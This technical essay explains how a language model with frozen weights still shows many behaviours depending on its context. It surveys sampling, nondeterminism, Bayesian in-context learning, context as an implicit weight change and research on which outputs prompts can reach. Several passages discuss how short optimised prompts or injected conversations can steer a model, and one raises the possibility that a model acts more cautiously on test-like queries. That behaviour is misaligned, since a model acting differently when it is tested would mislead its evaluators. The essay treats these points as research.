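# Frozen weights and the range of behaviors a language model can show

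## What is fixed when a model's weights are frozen

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, also called parameters. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights by no longer adjusting them, so everyone who uses that version of the model gets answers computed with the same weights.

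A frozen model still behaves in many ways. It will translate a contract for one user and debug a program for another, and it may refuse a request under one company's instructions that it would carry out under another's. The extent of this variation matters to anyone who tests a model before release, because the public will give it inputs that the testers did not try.

### From weights to actions

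The model's context is everything it reads before its next output. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation), the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier output. The context grows as a conversation goes on. The history, h, is the record of that context in order.

The network uses the history to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Picking the token is called sampling. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a setting called the temperature, T, which sharpens the probabilities when T is below 1 and flattens them when T is above 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31%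 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, the resulting rule is called a policy. A policy gives the probability of each next action after each history. It is usually written π_θ(a | h), where θ stands for the weights, h for the history and a for the action, which can be a reply, a search query or a command that edits a file.

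To act, the model needs a harness: software that builds its context, runs its tools and feeds back the results. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) formalises what this software does. A serialiser φ turns the history into a string of tokens. The model and its sampling rule, together q, produce a continuation y of that string. A parser ψ then extracts an action from y, or registers that y contains none. So π(a | h) is the probability that ψ(y) = a when y comes from q(· | φ(h)), and the weights enter only through q. A company can therefore change its agent's policy by editing the serialiser, the parser or the temperature, without changing the weights. When a history is too long for the model to take in, the harness automatically cuts or summarises it, and the model responds to the shortened version.

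*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) also models the environment. At step t, the agent draws an action a_t from π_θ(· | h_{t−1}). The environment returns a record x_t, such as a web page or an error message, with a probability that depends on the history and the action. The new history h_t is the old one with a_t and x_t added. The weights θ stay the same throughout.

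### Three meanings of "fixed"

In an example with invented figures, a coding agent finds a folder of old log files. Its weights are frozen, and its harness and sampling settings are unchanged. The model has a 0.1% probability of deleting the folder immediately if the system prompt requires confirmation before any deletion, and a 60% probability if the prompt tells it to finish the job without interrupting the user.

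Both of these numbers are fixed, because freezing the weights fixes the entire function that the weights define. That function assigns probabilities to actions after every possible history, including histories that nobody has ever typed.

When a user begins, though, the first part of the function's input is already filled in. Let c be this starting context and g be whatever comes after it. With c fixed, π_θ(a | c, g) is a rule for responding to g, and a different c gives a different rule with the same θ. All the rules that one set of weights yields as c varies make up its family of policies, and the two system prompts above pick out two members. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) illustrates how quickly the members add up. It places a second, trainable policy in the harness, which only chooses the context for a frozen model. The options for prompt style, retrieval, memory,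 planning, verification and the number of steps allowed combine into 729 configurations, not counting any variation in the user's input. This is a count of contexts, some of which may produce near-identical behavior.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the same division, with pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of text) learning a family of possible procedures and the prompt selecting one of them. He offers this as a useful mental model rather than a theorem.

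Observed behavior is a third thing, and it varies even when c does not. It varies partly because of sampling. If the probability of deletion is 0.1%, a set of 100 trial runs has about a 90% chance of containing no deletions, while a set of 100,000 will contain about 100. It also varies with the environment. In one run the folder may be locked, so an error message enters the history and the next action is based on an input that did not occur in the other runs. Two testers can therefore observe the same policy and correctly report different behavior.

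### The fixed-object argument

People who test models often treat a frozen one as a single object with stable properties. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out the reasoning in full. A developer trains a model and freezes it, evaluators such as a government institute test it, and the developer deploys it. Nothing that users type alters the weights, so the deployed model is the one that was tested. On this view, the evaluation stays valid until the next update, when the evaluators test again.

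The argument looks strongest when frozen weights are compared with continual learning, the alternative that worries the Initiative, in which weights keep changing during use. The post describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Users push back when CodeBot refuses something, many of them for honest reasons. If the updates favor whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less, and after six months the report on its refusals is out of date. Freezing the weights prevents this drift. It also makes some faults easier to repair. An operator can delete a harmful document that the model has been retrieving, whereas the Initiative knows of no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

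Test results on a frozen model stay valid over time. Anyone with the same weights, harness and sampling settings can rerun a recorded history a year later and should get the same probabilities. One user's conversation cannot change what the next user gets unless the harness carries text from one to the other. A frozen CodeBot may well back down when a user pushes back, because the pushback is part of the history, but the effect ends with the conversation.

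On the family-of-policies view, an evaluation does not necessarily remain valid just because the function has not changed. Evaluators measured π_θ at the histories they supplied. Freezing the weights guarantees that the probabilities at those histories will stay the same, but it does not establish how they relate to the probabilities at the other histories users will supply. The result carries over only if the histories in deployment resemble those in the test in whatever respects affect the behavior. That may be true of a given product, but freezing the weights does not make it true.

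The Initiative concedes that behavioral testing can cover only a sample of the enormous space of possible prompts. It also distinguishes continual learning from memory features and document retrieval, because these leave the weights unchanged. But they do change h, and the probabilities depend on both h and θ. The Initiative also warns that a continually learning model might come to recognise test-like queries and respond to them more cautiously. A frozen model could do the same from the start, because a single function can give different probabilities after test-like histories than after ordinary ones.

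The post's account of freezing is good enough for its purpose, which is to compare frozen models with changing ones. But it causes problems when someone uses it as a general reason to trust old test results.

### Learning without changing weights

The Initiative lists several drawbacks of freezing, including that CodeBot cannot learn a team's coding conventions and will repeat a mistake after a hundred corrections. This is true across separate conversations that share no text. Within one conversation, the correction stays in the history and can affect every later answer. A harness can also load a file of conventions into every conversation. Neural network researchers were discussing whether this counts as learning long before large language models existed.

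Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that work by changing weights. They concluded that a system can show learning behavior while none of its connections change. To demonstrate this, they converted a network trained with backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights from errors, into a fixed-weight system.

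A learning algorithm takes the current weights w, an input x and the correct answer y, and computes new weights w′ = U(w, x, y). The rule U stays the same at every step. A recurrent network feeds its activations, the temporary values its units hold while it runs, back into itself at the next step. It can therefore store w among its activations and use its permanent connections to compute U. An observer would see it learn from examples, even though its connections never change. *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), by the same two researchers, states this as an equivalence between learning algorithms and dynamic systems whose equations have fixed coefficients. Their *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (1993) describes a setup even closer to prompting, in which the variable weights are inputs to the network instead of being stored inside it. In the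 example they worked through, this only doubled the number of neurons.

Later papers returned to this idea. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) cites a 1999 paper by Younger, Conwell and Cotter on fixed-weight learning. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) states the idea in modern terms, saying that after training, a recurrent network's weights contain the learning algorithm and its activations hold what that algorithm learns. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their result covers interactive learners that run for a limited number of steps and meet certain smoothness conditions. For any such learner and any positive tolerance, some frozen transformer matches the learner's action probabilities to within that tolerance after every permitted history.

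These existence theorems show that a model with frozen weights can exhibit learning behavior, but they leave open whether ordinary training produces such weights. Zhao makes the same reservation about transformer theory in general. Wu and colleagues add some experimental support. They trained transformers to execute three such learners, though they used the learners' own behavior as the training target.

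### When the same input gives different output

Real computers only approximate the exact function π_θ described so far, which always gives the same probabilities for the same weights and context. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and the hardware does not always perform them in the same order.

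Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. He sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. Greedy decoding should have given the same answer every time, but he got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

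Thinking Machines attributes the variation to the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and users can't control how many other people are sending requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another common explanation, that the parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this because the computations in a model's forward pass give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. He's experiment supports the server-load account, since all 1,000 answers were identical once he had replaced the relevant routines with ones whose order of addition ignores batch size. The improved routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard ones.

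The discrepancies start out tiny and matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After that point the two texts differ, and most of the later divergence comes from applying the same function to different texts. Long chains of reasoning give this many chances to happen. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. On a second mathematics benchmark, the same model's 16-bit figure was about 1 point, so the 9-point figure is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

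Engineers can remove much of this variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of operations in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and got bit-for-bit identical results from those layers on three generations of GPU. They also found differences that looked like hardware noise but came from the prompt. The prompt template of one model they tested, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into the system prompt, so test runs that continued past midnight gave the model a different context under nominally identical settings. Until they pinned the date, runs that spanned two days produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, where there would otherwise have been none.

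## How a context selects one policy from the family

Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, but a different system prompt can change the model's behavior altogether. Two explanations of this are compatible because they cover different aspects of the computation. The Bayesian explanation describes what a network learns to compute when it trains on many tasks at once. The other describes how a context enters a transformer's arithmetic, where it has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights.

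### Training on many tasks

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) set out the Bayesian account in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They define a task, τ, as a source of sequences with its own probabilities, such as a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A training program repeatedly clears the network's memory, draws a task at random from a distribution P(τ), generates a sequence from that task, and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction error on the sequence. The network never receives the name of the task, so it has to predict each token x_n from the earlier tokens, x_<n, alone.

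The best possible predictor in this position is a mixture over tasks:

ξ(x_n | x_<n) = ∫ P(x_n | x_<n, τ) P(τ | x_<n) dτ

Here P(x_n | x_<n, τ) is the prediction that would be right if the task were τ, and P(τ | x_<n) is the probability of that task given the tokens so far. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(x_<n | τ) P(τ), the probability of those tokens under τ times the frequency of τ in training. The integral adds up the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each by the probability of its task. Every new token shifts weight toward the tasks that made it likely.

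Training moves the network toward this formula without anyone programming it in. Training measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. On average, the network's log loss exceeds that of ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ξ‖π_θ). This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Reducing the average loss therefore brings π_θ closer to ξ, and the two become equal if the architecture can represent ξ and training fully converges.

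When both conditions hold, P(τ) is the network's prior over tasks. A starting context c reweights the tasks, and the reweighted mixture is the policy that responds to whatever follows c.

### Eight heads in a row

Genewein and colleagues tested this on coins, because there they could compute the exact answer. They trained a small transformer and a small recurrent network on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads, τ, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For these coins the integral reduces to a formula known as Laplace's rule:

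probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Before any flips, the formula gives 1/2. Suppose the first eight flips are heads. A coin with bias τ produces eight heads with probability τ⁸, so the weight on each coin is now proportional to τ⁸. The mixture's prediction is ∫τ·τ⁸ dτ divided by ∫τ⁸ dτ, which is (1/10)/(1/9), or 9/10. Coins with a bias of 0.9 now have about 110 times the weight of fair coins, although the two were equally common in training.

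The network's parameters are the same at the ninth flip as at the first, but its activations have changed. When the researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions, one dimension followed the number of flips and the other followed the ratio of heads to tails, which are the quantities used in Laplace's rule.

The context also affects how strongly the network responds to further evidence. When the context is empty, a single head raises the predicted probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. After eight heads, a ninth raises it only from 9/10 to 10/11. Many contexts select the same policy. For example, an ideal predictor makes the same predictions after six heads followed by two tails as it does after two tails followed by six heads.

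A context can be chosen to make the network behave like a predictor for one particular coin. Genewein and colleagues tried this with a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A long prompt should work, since training included such coins. By Laplace's rule, 100 flips with 20 heads give a prediction of 21/102, or about 0.206, and another head raises it only to about 0.214. Short prompts do worse. The researchers tried all 64 sequences of six flips, and none gave the best achievable performance. This is because, by the same rule, six flips give a prediction of 1/8 with no heads and 1/4 with one head, and in both cases the next few flips still move the prediction considerably.

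They did succeed with a soft prompt, a prefix of six vectors that an optimiser tunes directly and that need not correspond to any sequence of flips. With this prefix, the model predicted optimally over the 50 flips used for tuning and only slightly worse up to 200. A user typing into a chat window cannot supply such vectors. Even soft prompts failed on some other targets, which a later section covers.

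### Context as a temporary change of weights

The Bayesian account treats the network as a black box. Inside, a transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention layer gathers information from the context into a vector for the current token. The feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, receives information about the context only through that vector, which it first multiplies by a matrix of weights, W.

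Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for token x with no context, and A(C, x) its output with context C. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the block computes the same output in either of two ways. It can process x with the context and the original weights W, or process x without the context and with the weights W + ΔW, where

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

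For example, with single numbers in place of vectors, let W be 4, and let the attention output be 2 without the context and 3 with it. With the context, the first step of the MLP gives 4 × 3 = 12. The formula for ΔW gives 4 × (3 − 2) × 2 / 4 = 2, so the altered weight is 6, and without the context the first step gives 6 × 2 = 12. Every later step receives the same number in both cases, so the result is the same.

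With real vectors, ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. Adding it to W changes the output for inputs along the direction of A(x) but not for inputs perpendicular to it. ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that gives the MLP the same first step, though it can still be large if the context greatly alters the attention output.

The theorem requires A(x) to be nonzero. Its simplest form leaves out skip connections, which carry a block's input around a layer and add it to the output. To include these, Dherin and colleagues had to alter a bias (a constant the block adds at the end) as well as W. In a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression, the altered network and the original agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended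 the result to blocks that normalise their inputs.

Many current models have no such biases, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) altered other parameters instead in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They proved the equivalence for the designs behind Gemma, Llama and several other model families, and extended it to whole networks by correcting one block at a time. On a few short prompts, they compared Google's Gemma 3 1B, given the prompt, with an altered copy that was not given it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two produced the same token at every step. In a 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more numerically stable version of the alteration raised this to 100%.

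The altered weights work for only one token. Suppose that another token in the example above has an attention output of 1 without the context and 4 with it. This token needs a weight of 16, whereas the first needed 6, so no single weight can replace the context for both tokens. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the alteration for every token the model generated.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B on example inputs with and without an instruction. They then used least squares to find the single weight change that best matched the instruction's effect across all the examples. The table gives the accuracy of the original model with the instruction and of the altered model without it.

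| Task | Instruction in context | Fixed weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Recalling entries from an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The fixed weight change reproduces the effect of arithmetic instructions from as few as ten examples, but it loses much of the effect on capitals. It also does much worse on the invented dictionaries when the questions are worded differently from the examples. A prompt is therefore more flexible than the single weight change that best approximates it.

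These results bear on the argument that a frozen model is still the model that evaluators tested. Most people would want new tests after an engineer edited a model's weights. A new context is mathematically equivalent to such an edit in its effect on the next token, although it affects only the conversation that contains it.

The equivalence does not explain why context tends to help, because the theorem also holds for a network with random, untrained weights, whose response to a prompt is useless. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the hardware never computes it, and Goldwaser and colleagues point out that their proof does not show that a transformer runs any such learning algorithm.

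Dherin and colleagues partly close this gap. They write the changes that accumulate as a prompt gets longer as steps of gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce an error. They acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way. But for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, they show that processing a list of examples has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the prediction error for those examples. They also compared the implicit changes in a trained transformer with the changes from ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that the two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. Both the derivation and the experiment concern linear regression, so they are only suggestive evidence about language models.

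### Learning by trial and error

An agent, unlike a predictor of coin flips, influences what it finds out, so it needs a policy for gathering information as well as for using it.

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. If an arm has paid out on six of eight pulls and all probabilities were equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives it a 7/10 chance of paying out next time. An arm the agent has never pulled has a 1/2 chance. The agent should choose the familiar arm if it has only one pull left, but with a hundred left it may do better to try the new one, which could pay out 90% of the time.

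In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network to handle this trade-off without further weight changes. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, and its activations carried over from one pull to the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over a series of pulls on one bandit, then reset the activations before starting on a new bandit. Because the best arm differed each time, the weights had to encode a procedure for finding it. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the activations. The objective has no explicit term for exploration, but an agent that explores early collects more reward later.

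Duan and colleagues then ran the trained network on 1,000 new bandits at each of several sizes. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it averaged 83.5 payouts. The Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for this kind of problem, averaged 82.8, and random choice averaged 49.9. On the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, it caught up. A network of this design could therefore hold the better procedure in fixed weights, but their reinforcement learning had not produced it.

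Six years later, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got a similar result from prediction alone. They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents on many tasks, including their poor early attempts, and trained a transformer to continue these histories. Because the agents' actions improve over time, a model that accurately continues a record of poor attempts will produce somewhat better ones. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved at new tasks as its own attempts accumulated in its context, and it could improve with less experience than the original agents needed.

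Algorithm distillation is the closer parallel to language models, which also begin by learning to continue recorded sequences. But it relied on special data, and *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method can require learning histories from thousands of separate training runs. The paper also cites evidence that the ability to adapt in context is unstable and can fade as training continues, with the network coming to rely instead on information stored in its weights. Neither *RL²* nor algorithm distillation shows how good a learning procedure ordinary language model training produces.

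### Facts that flip during a conversation

The experiments so far involve small networks or simple tasks. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how context affects representations inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chatbot model from Google.

Researchers can often find a weighted sum of a model's activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones. They call this a linear representation of factuality. To find one, Lampinen and colleagues collected yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then used logistic regression to find the weighted sum that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

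A sum found this way might track the answer the model is inclined to give rather than the correct one. This happened when the researchers added a prompt declaring an "opposite day", which reversed the scores within a few exchanges. They therefore included opposite-day examples when fitting the sum for the main experiments, so that it had to pick out the correct answer even when the prompt called for the wrong one.

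The researchers then inserted two conversations into the model's context as though the model had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After these conversations, the factuality scores for related questions reversed, with incorrect answers scoring higher than correct ones. Scores for unrelated science questions stayed roughly the same.

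The model's answers changed too. Accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% with no prior conversation to 0% after the chakra conversation. Accuracy on questions about the model's consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The correct answers to those questions are open to dispute, and the researchers included the chakra conversation partly to have a clearer case. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation.

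Replies that another system wrote in a model's place can change how the model behaves. Gemma had written neither of these two conversations, and when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, they saw a similar reversal. This is less surprising given that the model receives the history as text, with no separate record of who wrote it.

Material presented as fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. In another test, the context contained a user's request for a story and the chatbot's story. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected the scores. One about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model under test, affected them somewhat more. When the context was a debate between two chatbots about their own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A final exchange in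 which the chatbot criticised its earlier claims about chakras partly undid the reversal.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role suggested by the conversation, and that its knowledge has not fundamentally changed. This fits the Bayesian account well. If the assistant praised chakras earlier in the conversation, that is evidence that its next reply comes from a speaker who believes in them, and a story it wrote on request is weaker evidence. The study did not test this interpretation against alternatives, though.

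The study also covered only a few conversations. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker form of the effect, and the 4B version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but its 52% accuracy on the consciousness questions was too low for the researchers to test it further. Because they measured activations after the answer was in the text, they could not establish that the reversed scores caused the wrong answers.

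In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues intervened on the activations just before the answer, pushing them in a direction that made "yes" more likely in an empty context. The same push made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. An engineer who calibrates a lie detector or a steering tool on short prompts therefore cannot assume that it will work the same way late in a conversation, even with the same weights.

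### How far the Bayesian account extends to large models

The coin experiment is convincing because the researchers chose P(τ) themselves. They could work out in advance that eight heads should lead to a prediction of 9/10, and then check. Nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in the text that trains a large language model, so if a model responds unexpectedly to a prompt, people can always say that its prior must have been different from what they assumed. The account can still explain why more examples of a task usually help, but it rarely gives a numerical prediction that an experiment could contradict.

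Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can all make a large model deviate from the Bayesian ideal. They also cite research arguing that natural language resembles the many-task training their theory assumes, and they expect models to get closer to the ideal as they improve.

Even small transformers can fall short of the ideal on tasks they were trained for. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts containing strings of bits, each labeled by a hidden rule. When the rule required certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0, the transformers learned to reach 100% accuracy within 70 examples. They failed on parity rules, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd.

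In the easiest parity task, two of ten positions mattered, so there were only 45 possible rules. Any two of these rules disagree on half of all strings, so each random example has a 50% chance of eliminating any given wrong rule. After twelve examples, there is only about a 1% chance that any wrong rule remains. An exact Bayesian predictor would almost certainly predict correctly by then, but the transformer was only 53.7% accurate after 139 examples. A simple feed-forward network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 100%.

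The transformers did learn parity rules of this kind when they trained on prompts that opened with a few examples chosen to identify the rule uniquely. So they could apply a parity rule, but ordinary training had not given them a procedure for inferring one from random examples. On some other tasks, a single transformer learned two procedures and used the faster one when the prompt opened with specially chosen examples and the slower one when it did not. Here the context selected the learning procedure as well as the answer, but only from the procedures that training had produced.

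Some inputs also work in ways the theory does not describe. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could bring an untrained transformer close to optimal prediction on coin flips, even though the network had random weights and so had no learned prior to update. Its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning.

Better training would not remove every exception, because the theory's guarantee holds only on average. D(ξ‖π_θ) weights each history by its probability under the training distribution. A history with a probability of one in a billion contributes almost nothing, so a network can have a very low average loss and still respond to that history quite differently from the ideal mixture. Long conversations, unusual documents and deliberately strange prompts can produce such histories.

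## Whether some context can produce any behavior

Training hardly constrains how a model responds to very rare contexts, so a frozen model might do anything if someone found the right context. In the loosest sense, this is true of every ordinary language model, but a stricter version of the claim can be disproved with simple arithmetic.

### Probability thresholds and length limits

A model's reachable set contains the outputs it can produce from at least one allowed context. This definition is useful only if it specifies how probable the output must be and how long the context can be.

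A useful definition of the reachable set includes only strings that have at least some minimum probability, p. If any probability above zero were enough, every string would be reachable, whatever the weights. This is because software turns a model's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is always above zero, so every token has some chance of coming next after any history. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would count as reachable with a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰. Many products discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but that is a feature of the software around the model.

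Now suppose that the context can be as long as the user likes. The user can paste in any text and ask for it back, so a model that copies reliably can produce almost anything. The definition therefore also needs a maximum length, k:

R(k, p) = { y : π_θ(y | c) ≥ p for some context c of at most k tokens }

These two limits let us bound the number of reachable outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^k contexts of k tokens, and shorter contexts add hardly any. After any one context, the probabilities of all outputs of a given length add up to 1, so at most 1/p of those outputs can have a probability of p or more. At most about V^k/p outputs of that length are therefore reachable. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten-token contexts and a p of 1%, there are about 10⁴⁷ contexts and at most about 10⁴⁹ reachable outputs. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of them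 is reachable, whatever the weights are.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so their absence matters little. People usually care about behaviors, such as insulting the user, and an enormous number of strings would count as an insult. The counting limit does not rule out this behavior, because one context that produces any of these insults is enough.

The limit is much tighter for policies. Suppose a user wants to put the same prompt before each of 1,000 yes/no questions and get a particular pattern of answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰¹. With greedy decoding, each prompt gives one pattern, so ten-token prompts can select at most about 10⁴⁷ of them. Reaching every pattern would require prompts of at least 65 tokens, even if every prompt produced a different pattern.

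### Language models as controlled systems

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. They were responding to outrageous remarks that users had led a popular chatbot to make earlier that year. Their definition of the reachable set includes a probability threshold, and they call a model controllable if a user can make it produce any meaningful sentence almost with certainty. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet, which excludes random strings.

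In the first version of this definition, the user chooses only the opening token. No model is controllable in that sense, because each opening token can give at most one complete sentence a probability above 50%, and there are far more meaningful sentences than tokens. Soatto and colleagues then let the user write part of a sentence or take turns in a conversation.

For conversations, the paper proves that a model is controllable only if its response is surjective, meaning that some earlier conversation leads to each possible response. It also proves that a stricter condition is sufficient: with the rest of the conversation held fixed, each choice of one particular token leads to a different response, and together the choices cover every response. But to conclude that real chatbots are controllable, the paper postulates that a well-trained model is surjective and that its map between meanings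 is effectively one-to-one. This assumes most of the conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that there are too many sentences to test it exhaustively. The paper is more useful for its definitions than as evidence about any actual model.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and measured reachability. They chose a target token for each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then searched automatically for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if prompts of up to k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of the targets. For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97% of the targets, then k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

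They tested three open-weight models of the time, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. When the target was the token that actually came next in the Wikipedia article, the search succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 passages. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. They also chose targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, and on Falcon-7b the search reached 46% of these. Among the targets it reached, the prompts for unlikely tokens were about as long as those for likely ones. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

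These figures are lower bounds. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, so a shortage of prompts can't explain why the search failed on more than half of the evenly chosen targets. For each of those targets, either no ten-token prompt works or the search missed the ones that do. The experiments also tested only single-token outputs.

Bhargava and colleagues proved that a single self-attention layer cannot produce some outputs. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, one from each token it can see. Some of these tokens belong to the fixed text, and up to k belong to the prompt. Suppose the fixed text alone produces an output with a component of length D perpendicular to the desired output. The prompt tokens have to cancel this component.

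Let g be the total attention score of the fixed tokens before the layer normalises the scores, and S the total for the prompt tokens. In the combined average, the unwanted component shrinks to Dg/(g + S). The prompt's contribution is at most BS/(g + S), where B is the length of the longest vector that one prompt token can contribute. Cancellation therefore requires that Dg ≤ BS. If no prompt token can score more than s, then S is at most ks, and the desired output is unreachable whenever

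D > k × Bs/g

For example, if D is 6 and Bs/g is 1.5, no prompt of three tokens or fewer can produce the output. B and s depend on how far the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector and on the size of the token vectors. The bound grows in proportion to the prompt length k, so it rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. An output the bound doesn't rule out may still be unreachable for other reasons.

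The theorem covers one attention layer in isolation. In a full transformer, residual (skip) connections greatly affect what the network can produce.

### Surjective networks

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked which network designs are surjective as functions from vectors to vectors. Many designs fail for some weights. For example, an attention layer outputs zero for every input if its value weights are all zero. They therefore call a design "almost always surjective" if the weight settings that fail take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights and, for every other setting, the outputs that no input produces take up zero volume in the space of outputs. They argue that training is extremely unlikely to end at one of the failing settings because it involves a good deal of randomness.

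For the design that most current language models use, the result holds without any exceptions. This design is called pre-layer normalization. Each layer f receives a normalised copy of its input x, rescaled to a standard length, and the residual connection adds the original x to the result:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

However large x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero. Because f is continuous, its output on these inputs has length at most some number M, so g moves x by at most M. For example, suppose x is a single number rather than a vector, M is 3, and the desired output is 10. Then g(7) is at most 10 and g(13) is at least 10. Since g is continuous, g(x) must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

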